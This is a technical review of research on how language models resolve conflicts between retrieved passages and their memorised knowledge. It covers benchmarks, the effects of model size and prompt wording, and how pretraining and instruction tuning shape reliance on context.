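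Fouilhé and colleagues used false statements about capital cities to test whether 31 open models answer from memory more often when a country is mentioned frequently. They estimated how often each country's name appears in ordinary text. In 17 models, memory answers were clearly more common for frequently mentioned countries. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, frequency made no difference. Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, so they may have seen even rare countries often enough to remember their capitals firmly. The word counts may also poorly reflect Qwen's training data, which its developers haven't released.

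How often a fact changes may matter more than how well known it is. Augenstein reports experiments with DynamicQA, a set of questions about static, changing and disputed facts. Passages influenced models less on facts that change regularly than on facts that never change, and frequency of change predicted resistance better than popularity did. A passage about Peru's president would therefore have less effect than a false one about a settled historical date, which is the reverse of what a search assistant needs. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But PopQA consists mostly of stable facts, such as who directed a film, and an edit to an entry rarely means the fact has changed.

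### Model size, post-training and question wording

Larger models in the 31-model study tended to give the remembered answer more often. Across all models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and the share of answers taken from memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more than every smaller one. The correlation was 0.85 within the Qwen3 base models and 0.20 within GPT-2.

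Larger models also know more. The share of facts that the Pythia models could recall when shown no false statement rose from 13% in the smallest to 53% in the largest. For capitals, which most models with over a billion parameters knew, the correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.48 overall, but only 0.14 among the post-trained Qwen3 models. Size seems to increase reliance on memory, but less than the pooled figure suggests.

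Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, did not consistently raise or lower the share of answers that came from memory. On average, it lowered that share by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Some individual changes were larger. On book authors, post-training cut the share by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and raised it by 61.6 points in Ministral-3-8B Instruct. The researchers gave every model the same plain text, without the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, so the figures may not match how these models behave in a product.

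Prompt wording mattered even more. Qwen3-14B changed the most. It never gave the remembered capital when the false statement was followed by a question in question-and-answer form, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. The two prompts differ in more than phrasing, since "of course" suggests that a well-known fact will follow. Still, a ranking of models from one wording may not hold for another.

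The position of the unrelated prose can also matter. Pythia 2.8B often followed the false statement when the prose stood between the statement and the question. When the same prose came first and the statement came directly before the question, only 40.7% of answers followed the statement. One might expect the statement to have more influence when it is closer to the question.

### When several passages disagree

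Search systems usually return more than one passage, and some may support the model's memory while others contradict it. Xie and colleagues tested this by adding passages on either side. GPT-4 gave the remembered answer 9% of the time with two passages against it and none for it. With one on each side it did so 65% of the time, and with one for and two against, 50%. ChatGPT's figures were 4%, 43% and 30%. (All of these are memorization ratios, so they leave out "uncertain" replies.)

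The researchers call this confirmation bias. The rise from 9% to 65% isn't enough to prove it, because the second passage is evidence for the remembered answer, and a model with no memory would also split its answers between two opposing passages. ChatGPT even chose the remembered answer less than half the time when the sides were equal. The tested model had also written the supporting passage itself, which may have made it easier to accept.

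ChatGPT was much less likely to use a passage that contradicted its memory when the passage gave an answer without an argument. Cutting the opposing passage down to a single sentence stating the answer reduced ChatGPT's use of it from 56.7% to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage down in the same way made little difference, as ChatGPT gave the remembered answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% before.

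The order of the passages can affect a model's answer more than their content does. Llama 2 7B gave the remembered answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last. PaLM 2 also favoured the last passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and GPT-4 hardly changed. When the passage ChatGPT had relied on was split into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the opposing passage, which was left intact, in 38% of cases.

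Passages may also agree only because they repeat the same claim. In the study of 31 models, when the false capital was stated twice instead of once, every Pythia model followed it 85% to 97% of the time. Two web pages that copy the same error could have a similar effect, although together they are no better evidence than one.

When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus adopted the false passage's answer less often. But their overall accuracy fell because they more often gave an answer that matched neither their memory nor the false passage.

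### Real documents and wrong memories

Most of these experiments use false passages, but a search system exists largely to correct a memory that is wrong or out of date. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested models whose memory was wrong. They asked questions from six datasets without passages and kept only those where a model's answer was wrong and contradicted the passage. They then asked those questions again with the unaltered passage, which always contained the right answer.

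When a passage contradicted a wrong answer from memory, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept that answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They far more often misread the passage and gave a different wrong answer. Averaged over the datasets, Llama 2 7B switched to the right answer 77.0% of the time, switched to a different wrong answer 21.3% of the time, and kept its old answer 1.6% of the time.

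This is compatible with the results with swapped names, because a wrong memory is often a weak one, and ClashEval shows that models give up weak memories more easily. But it suggests that tests with false passages overstate how often a search assistant will ignore a correct document. Augenstein similarly concludes from real web pages collected for fact-checking that conflicts with memory are rare in retrieved text and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject it.

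The few wrong answers that survived were more likely than usual to appear in the passage itself. One question asked who was the main performer at the Super Bowl halftime show. The model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and it kept that answer even though the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the remembered answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all passages, depending on the dataset, but in 32% to 88% of cases where the model kept its wrong answer. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias.

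To test whether models failed because the passage mentioned the remembered answer, the researchers blanked out part of that answer wherever it appeared. Models kept the wrong answer somewhat less often, but they didn't give the right one more often, so some of these failures were probably ordinary misreadings. The researchers also added the remembered answer after the passage, labelled as unrelated text. On Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%. A model might copy any name that appears just before the question, so the full increase can't be attributed to memory.

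This failure matters most for facts that change, because reports about a new office-holder often name the old one. For example, if an article on Fujimori's inauguration also mentions Castillo, a model with an outdated memory of Castillo in office may still answer "Castillo".

### Tasks that need the passage, memory or both

Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task as well as on whether the passage is true. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) gave five open models and GPT-5.2 five tasks using the same facts: copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, combining both, and answering from two conflicting passages.

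For each fact, the model received a passage that agreed with its memory, or a plausible or implausible one that contradicted it. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer. In one example, the model answers from memory that most people in an Indian village work in fishing, but the passage lists jobs in IT, medicine and trade.

A contradiction hardly affected copying, but it lowered scores in the other tasks, even when the prompt specified which source to use. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. An implausible passage is easier to ignore, which helps when the model has to answer from memory. When GPT-5.2 had to use the passage instead, its accuracy was about 31 points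 lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

Sun, Bai and Dredze also gave the plausible passages a rationale, a few sentences explaining why the passage's answer was right. The table gives the accuracy of two of the open models.

| Model and task | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Same, with rationale | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3% | 28.5% | 42.2% | 38.2% |
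| Mistral-7B, memory only | 62.6% | 18.4% | 6.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 85.5% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, memory only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 4.1% | 48.4% |

The rationale made both models rely more on the passage, which raised their scores when the passage was the right source and lowered them when it wasn't. However, OLMo2-7B scored slightly lower on the passage-only task with a rationale than without. Repeating the passage to match the length of the version with the rationale also helped with passage-only questions and did less harm to answers from memory. The rationale was part of the passage, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a prompt asks the model to explain its own reasoning.

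Models did worst when they had to report both answers. With a plausible contradiction, the five open models picked exactly the right pair from four options in 0% to 2.1% of cases when one answer had to come from memory, and in 0.2% to 10.2% when passages supported both answers. The main results use F1, a score that gives partial credit. A reply with only one of the two right answers gets an F1 of 67%, so the models' scores of 41% to 61% on the two-passage task are what one would expect if they nearly always picked only one answer.

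When models failed the two-passage task, repeating the opposing passage shifted them toward its answer. The share of failures in which they gave only the remembered answer fell from 37% to 15%, while the share in which they gave only the opposing answer rose from 23% to 48%.

The prompt may partly explain the poor results on the task that combines passage and memory. It instructed the model to use both its own knowledge and the source, warned that the source might be unreliable, and allowed more than one choice, but it didn't require both views. A model that weighed the two and picked one could reasonably be said to have followed the prompt.

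### Scoring faithfulness or correctness

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good answer. FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2024, rewards answers that are faithful to the passage. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing model safety, it has 4,992 pairs of questions and passages. Some passages lack the answer, and the model should say the answer is unknown. Others contradict each other, and the model should report the conflict. The rest contradict common knowledge, and the model should give the passage's answer anyway. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, reports that models had particular trouble with this last kind and often answered from common knowledge instead.

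The argument for scoring this way is that an operator can check and correct a collection of documents, but not a model's memory. If the model always follows the passages, the operator can trace a wrong answer to an error in a document and correct it. If the model silently replaces claims that contradict its memory, both the documents' errors and the model's mistaken replacements stay hidden. HalluLens adds that developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world, so following a false passage is a separate skill that needs its own test.

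ClashEval instead counts a reply as right only if it gives the true answer, whether that comes from the passage or the model's memory. Wu and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't repeat whatever a search returns, and they cite Google's AI summaries, which in 2024 advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. If a passage gives ten times the correct dose of a drug, a model that answers with the correct dose from memory passes ClashEval but would fail FaithEval's last kind of question.

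A model can't succeed on either benchmark with one fixed habit. Always copying from the passage fails FaithEval's unanswerable questions, and always ignoring it fails half of ClashEval. But ClashEval weights correct and false passages equally, which makes resistance to false passages look more valuable than it usually is. With half the passages false, Claude Opus scores 74.3% and GPT-4o 61.5%. If only 5% of the conflicts involved a false passage, the same behaviour would give them 88.5% and 87.4%.

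The equal weighting also makes methods that favour memory look better than they should. Wu and colleagues ranked the probability of each answer GPT-4o gave from memory against its other answers from memory, and that of each passage-based answer against its other passage-based answers. They used the remembered answer whenever it ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the model also kept wrong remembered answers about four times as often. Where most documents are right, the method could lower accuracy.

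Correctness is the better score for a system that searches the open web, provided that the test includes a realistic share of false pages. Faithfulness is still the better score for a system that searches a collection someone has already checked.

### Recognising each failure

A single reply rarely shows which failure has occurred. Most of the signs in this table come from comparing replies to the same question under different conditions.

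| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model keeps a wrong memory | It gives the same wrong answer with and without a true passage |
| The model adopts a false claim | It is right without the passage and gives the passage's false answer with it |
| A mention of the remembered answer misleads the model | It keeps that answer when the passage mentions it in another role, and corrects it when the tester removes the mention |
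| The model misreads the passage | It gives an answer that matches neither its memory nor the passage |
| The order of the passages decides | The answer changes when the tester swaps them |
| Repetition decides | The answer changes when the tester removes duplicate passages |
| The model reports only one side | It gives one answer although the prompt asks for every supported answer |
| The passage overrides an instruction to use memory | Accuracy is high with an agreeing passage and drops with a contradicting one |
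| The wording of the question decides | The answer switches between memory and passage when only the question changes |

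## What pretraining and instruction tuning teach about using a passage

Pretraining trains models only to predict the next token, yet base models already copy names and numbers from their input. Instruction tuning then changes how much they rely on a passage that contradicts their memory. Researchers have variously reported that this reliance rises, falls, or rises and then falls.

### How predicting text teaches copying

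Documents often repeat names. A news report may name Keiko Fujimori in its first sentence and again six paragraphs later. At the first mention, a model that hasn't stored the fact can only guess the name. At the later mention, it can copy the name from earlier in the text, which lowers the loss, the quantity that training reduces (−log p for a single token, where p is the probability the model gave that token). Copying works for any repeated name, including names that are new to the model, so training favours a general copying mechanism.

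*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a simple way that language models use earlier text. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. For example, if the text already contains "The cat sat on the mat", a second "The cat" raises the probability of "sat on the mat". According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), these heads form very early in pretraining regardless of the model's size, as long as it has several heads and at least two layers.

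To answer most questions, a model has to do more than repeat text literally. For example, a passage may include the fact that Fujimori "took office on 28 July", while the question is who the president is. The model has to find the fact despite the different wording and distinguish between the people in the passage.

### Three properties of the training text

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what kind of text teaches a model to use a passage. They trained an 8-layer model from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. They worded the training text, test passages and test sentences differently so the model couldn't succeed by matching whole sentences.

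Every 100 training steps, the model took three tests about 200 randomly chosen people. In the memory test, it received no passage and had to complete a sentence about someone from the training text. In the passage-use test, it had to answer a question about someone absent from the training text, using that person's biography supplied along with two others. In the conflict test, it had to answer a question about someone from the training text after receiving a biography with random false details.

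When each person's facts appeared only once in a document, the model learned to recall them but never learned to use a passage. Kim and colleagues then built documents from six shuffled paragraphs, with two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people. The first paragraph about a person still required memory, but the model could predict the facts in the second by looking back. Mixing three people stopped it from just copying the last birth date in the text. Models trained on these documents learned both skills. They learned to use passages first, probably because one copying mechanism works for everyone, while the model must memorize each person's facts separately.

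The resulting model relied on passages too much. When a passage contradicted what it had learned, it consistently gave the passage's answer, even though it assigned the right answer an average probability of 99.8% without a passage. The earlier paragraphs in its training text had never contained errors.

Next, the researchers replaced some facts in the earlier paragraph about each person with random false values and left the later paragraph correct. With only 1% of the values false, the model still followed the passage early in training, but it shifted to memory as its memory improved. They explain that always copying gives the right answer 99% of the time, so memory becomes the better source once it is more accurate than that.

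A short calculation shows how sharp this switch can be. Let m be the probability that memory is right and p the probability that the earlier paragraph is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent and exactly one source is right, the odds in favour of memory are

m × p : (1 − m) × (1 − p)

If 1% of paragraphs are wrong (p = 0.01) and m = 0.997, roughly the probability the model gave to correct answers about people in its training text, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 in favour of memory. For a person the model half remembers (m = 0.5), the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the paragraph. If no paragraph is ever wrong, p is zero and the odds never favour memory.

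By leading the model to rely on memory, the false values also made it worse at reading passages about people it had not memorized. Late in training, its attention on such passages had moved from the answer in the passage to the person's name in the question. Every person appeared equally often in the training text, so the model eventually memorized them all and gained little from looking back at earlier text.

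In real text, a few people appear constantly and most hardly ever. Kim and colleagues imitated this with a Zipf distribution, in which the person of rank r appears in proportion to 1/r. With 50,000 people, the most frequent one accounts for about 9% of all appearances and the thousandth for about 0.009%. The table shows how often the model could answer from a passage about an unfamiliar person at the end of this training.

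| False values in earlier paragraphs | All people equally frequent | Skewed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Like other tests on invented people, this one measures reading rather than context reliance. When the passage contradicted its memory, the model trained on skewed text with 1% false values came to prefer memory for the most frequent 5% of people. For the least frequent 5%, it kept following the passage, sometimes even when it could have recalled the right answer. The model trained on skewed text without false values mostly followed the passage, however confident it was in its memory.

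With a weaker skew, the model gradually lost its ability to use passages, and with a much stronger one, it did not learn to recall facts reliably from memory. Doubling the number of equally frequent people to 100,000 also prevented it from learning their facts within the same training time.

Kim and colleagues changed one property at a time, so their experiment isolates causes well. But they created errors by replacing values at random, whereas real documents on the web disagree most about things that change, such as who holds an office. If models learn distrust from contradictions, they might learn to distrust passages about those facts in particular. That would fit DynamicQA's finding that passages influence models less on changing facts, but the experiment doesn't test it.

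The researchers also warn that deduplication, or removing repeated text from training data, may make models worse at using passages. This goes beyond their evidence, because they varied repetition within a document, while deduplication often removes copies of whole documents and leaves repetition within a document in place.

### The same order in Pythia and OLMo

Pythia's developers released its weights from many points in pretraining, so Kim and colleagues could look for the same sequence in a real model. They used the capitals of real countries to test memory, 100 invented countries and their capitals to test passage use, and false capitals for real countries to test conflict between memory and the passage.

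Pythia 6.9B learned to use the supplied text before it could reliably recall capitals. When the text contradicted its memory, it first preferred the text and later its memory, though it remained good at answering from text about invented countries. Models from 70 million parameters upwards followed the same course, and the larger ones ended with a stronger preference for memory. By the end of training, Pythia 6.9B gave the remembered capital in 86.8% of conflicts and the supplied one in 5.3%. OLMo 7B, another open model, followed a similar sequence but ended with a weaker preference for memory, giving the remembered capital in 55.1% of conflicts and the supplied one in 38.9%.

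This agrees with the small-model results but does not prove that the same three properties were responsible, because nobody altered the pretraining text of Pythia or OLMo. Capitals are also among the best-known facts, so the test resembles the one on the invented people who appeared most often. The same models might have kept following the passage for obscure facts.

The context window, the length of text a model sees at once, may also affect how much the model memorizes during pretraining. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context window. On multiple-choice questions without passages, accuracy peaked at windows of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. The researchers argue that a model with more relevant text in view has less need to store facts.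 They prove that a longer window can lower but not raise the minimum information the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy. The proof doesn't show that trained models actually store less. The test questions were also short, so accuracy may have declined because models trained on very long inputs had less practice with such questions.

### Context reliance during instruction tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning increased models' reliance on context only at first, even though many instructions come with text to work on, such as a table to summarize or an itinerary to price. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets (Tulu, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested the models every 50 steps.

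During instruction tuning on Tulu, Llama 2 7B's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion, and they found it across the models and datasets they tested. Average scores on ordinary benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept rising long after context reliance had begun to fall, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the drop.

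The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about false world events. In another set, the model had to give familiar quotations with a different ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder". On the false world events, reliance on the context rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined.

Some test items have debatable answers. One passage describes an earthquake in 2030 that makes Afghanistan move its capital to Herat, and the question asks what the capital is. A model that answers "Kabul" could be ignoring the passage or answering about the present. Part of the early rise may also come from models learning the required answer format, which base models haven't been trained to use. Neither point easily explains the later fall, because the test items stayed the same and the models had already learned the format.

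The researchers then ruled out several simple explanations:

- Ordinary overfitting was unlikely, because context reliance could peak well before the model had seen the whole dataset once.
- New facts about the test subjects weren't the cause. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mentioned countries or capitals, and reliance on false passages about capitals still fell after the researchers removed them.
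- A shortage of examples with supplied text wasn't enough to explain it. Context reliance fell even when they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca that had such text.
- The prompt wasn't to blame either, since telling the model to answer only from the supplied text didn't prevent the drop.

Even training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the exact answer, first raised and then lowered reliance on context. The model may already know an answer, so it doesn't have to use the passage that contains it. If a model remembers that Lionel Messi plays for Argentina, it can correctly say which country he plays for without reading the attached overview of his career.

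Some training examples become easy to answer from memory partway through the answer. Suppose the supplied text names a country and the instruction asks for its five highest-scoring footballers. During training, the model is given the correct first footballer before it predicts the second. It can then infer the country from that footballer's name and stop using the text.

Goyal and colleagues found such examples by measuring how well the model predicted each response without the supplied text. They removed the quarter of Alpaca's examples with the most predictable responses and trained on the rest. Context reliance then barely dropped, and on SQuAD the same filter prevented the drop entirely. Having less data can't explain this on its own, because the version of Alpaca with only text-based examples was much smaller and still showed the drop.

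### Why the early gain reverses

Goyal and colleagues divide training examples that include a passage into two kinds. The model can answer context-critical examples only from the passage. In the others, which can be called redundant, the passage repeats what the model already knows.

This happens because training changes the weights most on examples the model still gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the gradient that raises that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.90 when p is 10%, but only 0.05 when p is 95%.

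Now suppose that the model divides its attention between the passage and the subject of the question, such as the name "Messi". More attention to the passage helps with context-critical examples. With redundant examples it can hurt, if the subject triggers a stronger memory than the clue in the passage. In simplified form, the net push towards the passage is

push = n_C × (1 − p_C) × g_C − n_R × (1 − p_R) × g_R

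Here n_C and n_R are the numbers of context-critical and redundant examples, and p_C and p_R are the probabilities of their correct answers. A shift of attention towards the passage helps the context-critical examples by g_C and hurts the redundant ones by g_R.

This illustration uses one example of each kind, with g_C = 6 and g_R = 3 (all figures are invented). Early in tuning, the model can't yet answer the context-critical example but can answer the redundant one from memory, so p_C = 0.10 and p_R = 0.98. The push is 0.90 × 6 − 0.02 × 3 = 5.34, strongly towards the passage. After attention has shifted, p_C might be 0.95 and p_R only 0.80. The push is then 0.05 × 6 − 0.20 × 3 = −0.30, so training moves attention back towards the subject.

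This formula explains the end of the rise better than it explains a long fall. If only attention changed, and in small steps, it would settle where the two terms cancel. The paper's theorem concerns a one-layer model with a suitably chosen learning rate, in which the first training step increases attention to the passage and the second reduces it.

Another of their results may help explain a longer decline. Training also stores the answers to context-critical examples in the weights, so the model gradually stops needing the passage to answer them, and fewer examples teach it to use the passage. Questions without any passage add to the effect because they strengthen attention to the subject alone.

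When the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, its average attention to the passage did rise and then fall. They don't treat this as proof, because information from a passage spreads through a deep network and may reach the answer via other tokens.

### Remedies and what they cost

Removing redundant examples kept models relying heavily on the context but lowered their scores on ordinary benchmarks. This method also requires data that separates the passage from the instruction, and many datasets combine the two.

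Goyal and colleagues also added training examples with counterfactual passages, so that answering from memory would be wrong. When these made up 10% of Alpaca, context reliance improved notably on the altered biographies, which resembled the added data. It didn't improve on the altered quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. On Tulu, where the added examples made up only 1% of the data, SQuAD accuracy didn't change significantly, but context reliance hardly improved and continued to decline.

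A third remedy updates only the weights that direct attention and freezes those more closely associated with stored facts. It made models rely more on the context for the false world events, but not for the biographies or quotations, and it could lower benchmark scores. All three results fit the proposed cause, but none of the remedies is an easy, general fix.

### The effect of the chat template

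Goyal and colleagues formatted each test question with the instruction data's chat template, which marks the user's words and the assistant's reply. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* that these markers alone can make a model worse at using its input.

In one study, researchers hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. They ran 400 tests on each of eight base models and their official instruction-tuned versions. Most tuned models retrieved less than their base versions when the prompt included the chat template, but much of the loss disappeared without it. Llama 2 13B Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. In the worst case, recall was 84.7% with the template and 99.3% without it.

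Tuning had therefore left the models' ability to find the sentence largely intact, but the template interfered with its use. With the template, the models put less attention on the user's text and more on the beginning of their own reply. When Wang and colleagues increased attention to the user's text, Llama 2 13B's recall rose only to 93.8%, and its score on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, fell slightly. The shift in attention seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

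Their explanation for the bias resembles the one for context-parametric inversion. The model learns to discount the user's text because many training responses don't depend on it. To estimate how many do, they measured how much attention a small tuned model paid to the user's words while processing each response. At their main threshold, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended on the supplied text. These shares vary with the threshold, and attention is an imperfect measure of dependence.

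Wang and colleagues kept the examples that did not depend on the supplied text and added a special token to the instructions that did. A user can later add the same token to tell the model to rely on the supplied text. The token raised accuracy on SQuAD in all nine pairings of three models with three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on the hidden-sentence test, where recall for Llama 2 7B tuned on ShareGPT rose from 33.8% to 70.1%.

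However, the same model's score for general helpfulness fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10, and two other models lost 0.3 to 0.4 points. The researchers conclude that the method leaves general ability intact, which holds for six of the nine comparisons. They suggest that the model may also associate the token with other features of the marked examples, such as their style.

The result matters for conflict tests because the same tuned model may seem to rely more or less on a passage depending on whether the tester uses the template. None of this directly measures context reliance, though, since the model has no memory that competes with the hidden sentence.

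### Rise, fall, or both

Kim and colleagues also tuned Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B on Tulu and found a large increase in context reliance. Before tuning, Pythia answered with the capital it remembered 86.8% of the time and the capital supplied in the context 5.3% of the time. After tuning, those shares were 18.3% and 77.7%. This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, who tuned the same Pythia model on a dataset of the same name.

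The findings disagree partly because Kim and colleagues report measurements only from before and after instruction tuning, while the Llama 2 7B results include measurements taken during it. Llama 2 7B also finished tuning slightly above its starting point, at about 35% compared with 30%. Testing it only before and after tuning would have shown this five-point gain but missed the 25-point fall from the peak. Pythia's context reliance may likewise have been higher partway through tuning than at the end.

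But this doesn't explain the size of the gap. When Goyal and colleagues tested Pythia with false capitals during tuning on Tulu, its shares of passage answers and remembered answers both stayed between roughly 25% and 60%. Both were well below Kim and colleagues' figures of 87% and 78%, so the tests must measure different things. Goyal and colleagues used invented histories and Tulu's chat template. Kim and colleagues used a simple question-and-answer format and report the same procedure before and after tuning. If they left out the template, that could have raised the tuned model's context reliance, given what Wang and colleagues found.

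The newer *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, without any chat template, and found a change in the opposite direction. Each false fact appeared either in a single sentence or in a longer passage with supporting details.

| Model | Conflict test | Before tuning | Peak | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B (Kim) | False capital | 5% | Not reported | 78% |
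| OLMo 7B (Kim) | False capital | 39% | Not reported | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B (Goyal) | Conflicts with memory | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Pandere) | One false sentence | 68% | Not reported | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Pandere) | Longer false passage | 98% | Not reported | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (Pandere) | One false sentence | 65% | Not reported | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (Pandere) | Longer false passage | 100% | Not reported | 88% |
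| Gemma 3 4B (Pandere) | One false sentence | 87% | Not reported | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Pandere) | Longer false passage | 100% | Not reported | 99% |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models sceptical of bare claims but leaves them open to claims with apparent evidence. Their prompts allow a simpler explanation. In one, the model has to continue the text "The official language of Afghanistan is French. The official language of Afghanistan is". A base model may write "French" because it tends to repeat word sequences, as an induction head does. Instruction tuning might weaken that tendency without making the model more sceptical.

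The longer passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a question, so evidence was not the only difference between them and the single sentences. Refusals explain little of the drop in context reliance. After tuning, Gemma gave neither answer on only 48 of 870 prompts, while its context reliance fell by 50 points.

The official versions had also gone through each company's own post-training, and the comparison of Qwen3 and Ministral-3 showed that the effects of post-training differ between model families. Results from the official versions therefore do not directly test what tuning on a dataset like Tulu does.

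Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that whether tuning makes a model rely more or less on memory can depend on the data. They tuned small models, already trained on the invented biographies, for 500 steps on text about only 1,000 people. When that text had no false values, a model that had learned to rely on its memory did so less. Tuning on text with false values made a model that had always followed passages rely more on memory, especially when it was confident. So there is little reason to expect instruction tuning to have a single effect on how much models rely on context.

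A model's ability to find an answer in its input can also change separately from its willingness to accept an answer that contradicts its memory. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through its post-training stages. Failures to recall information from the input fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after instruction tuning, then only to 49 and 48 after the later stages. This suggests that tuning can make a model much better at finding answers in its input, whether or not it changes that willingness.

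To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to save one model at many points during tuning and run both kinds of conflict test on each copy, with and without the chat template. Until then, developers tuning a model should measure its context reliance during training and in the format the product will use.

### Tuning with and without passages

A developer can also choose how many tuning examples include a passage. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned pairs of models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses, but gave only one model in each pair relevant passages with the examples.

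The table shows average scores on 11 question-answering datasets with passages supplied, and accuracy on one of them, NQ Conflict, whose passages contradict common knowledge.

| Base model | All 11, tuned without passages | All 11, tuned with passages | NQ Conflict, tuned without | NQ Conflict, tuned with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
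| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Gains averaged 5.5 points and were much larger when the passage contradicted memory. But Llama 2 lost 9.6 points on T-REx, a set of questions about simple facts, and Qwen lost 5.8 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. On seven general language tests, the two versions of Llama 3.1 scored almost the same, 68.2 and 68.4. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters still improved from 65.2 to 83.1 on NQ Conflict when tuned with a method that updates few weights.

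The models tuned with passages did worse when they had to answer from memory. Lee and colleagues suspected that these models had stored less of the training material, so they repeated the tuning with false answers, giving one model passages that supported those answers and the other no passages. The model without passages memorized more of the false answers and lost more of the facts it had stored before. The other model could use the passages to predict the answers, so it could fit the training data with less change to what it had stored.

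The choice of which tokens counted towards the loss also mattered. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the model to predict only the response. When they also trained it to predict the passage, Llama 3.1's average score with passages fell from 61.5 to 55.9, and its score on NQ Conflict fell from 72.3 to 47.0. They suggest that predicting the passage encourages the model to memorize it. However, recall without passages was as good or better.

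Uzunoglu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a constant number of passages, which shows that the relevance of the text matters and not just its presence. They tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions in health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's field. Models trained with more documents from that field did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents or the documents supported a wrong answer.

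These findings are compatible with context-parametric inversion, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models, while the inversion is a change during tuning. A model tuned with passages can end up well ahead of one tuned without them even if its context reliance has already fallen from its peak. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier studies had tuned their models on data without outside passages. That doesn't explain all of the evidence, since Goyal and colleagues also found a fall when they trained on SQuAD and on the part of Alpaca with supplied text.

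Many products need a model that can answer both from passages and from memory, because only some questions come with a passage. Lee and colleagues kept the number of training examples constant and included passages in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Increasing the share with passages generally improved answers from passages and slightly weakened answers from memory. The best balance was at 50%.

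Keeping two models worked slightly better than tuning a single model on a mixture of examples with and without passages. A simple rule sent questions with a passage to the model tuned with passages and all other questions to the one tuned without. Averaged over nine datasets, with and without passages, the two models together scored 56.7 and the single model scored 55.6. With a tuning method that uses less compute by training only a small set of extra weights, the scores were 54.5 and 53.0, and a developer can store one base model and two sets of extra weights.

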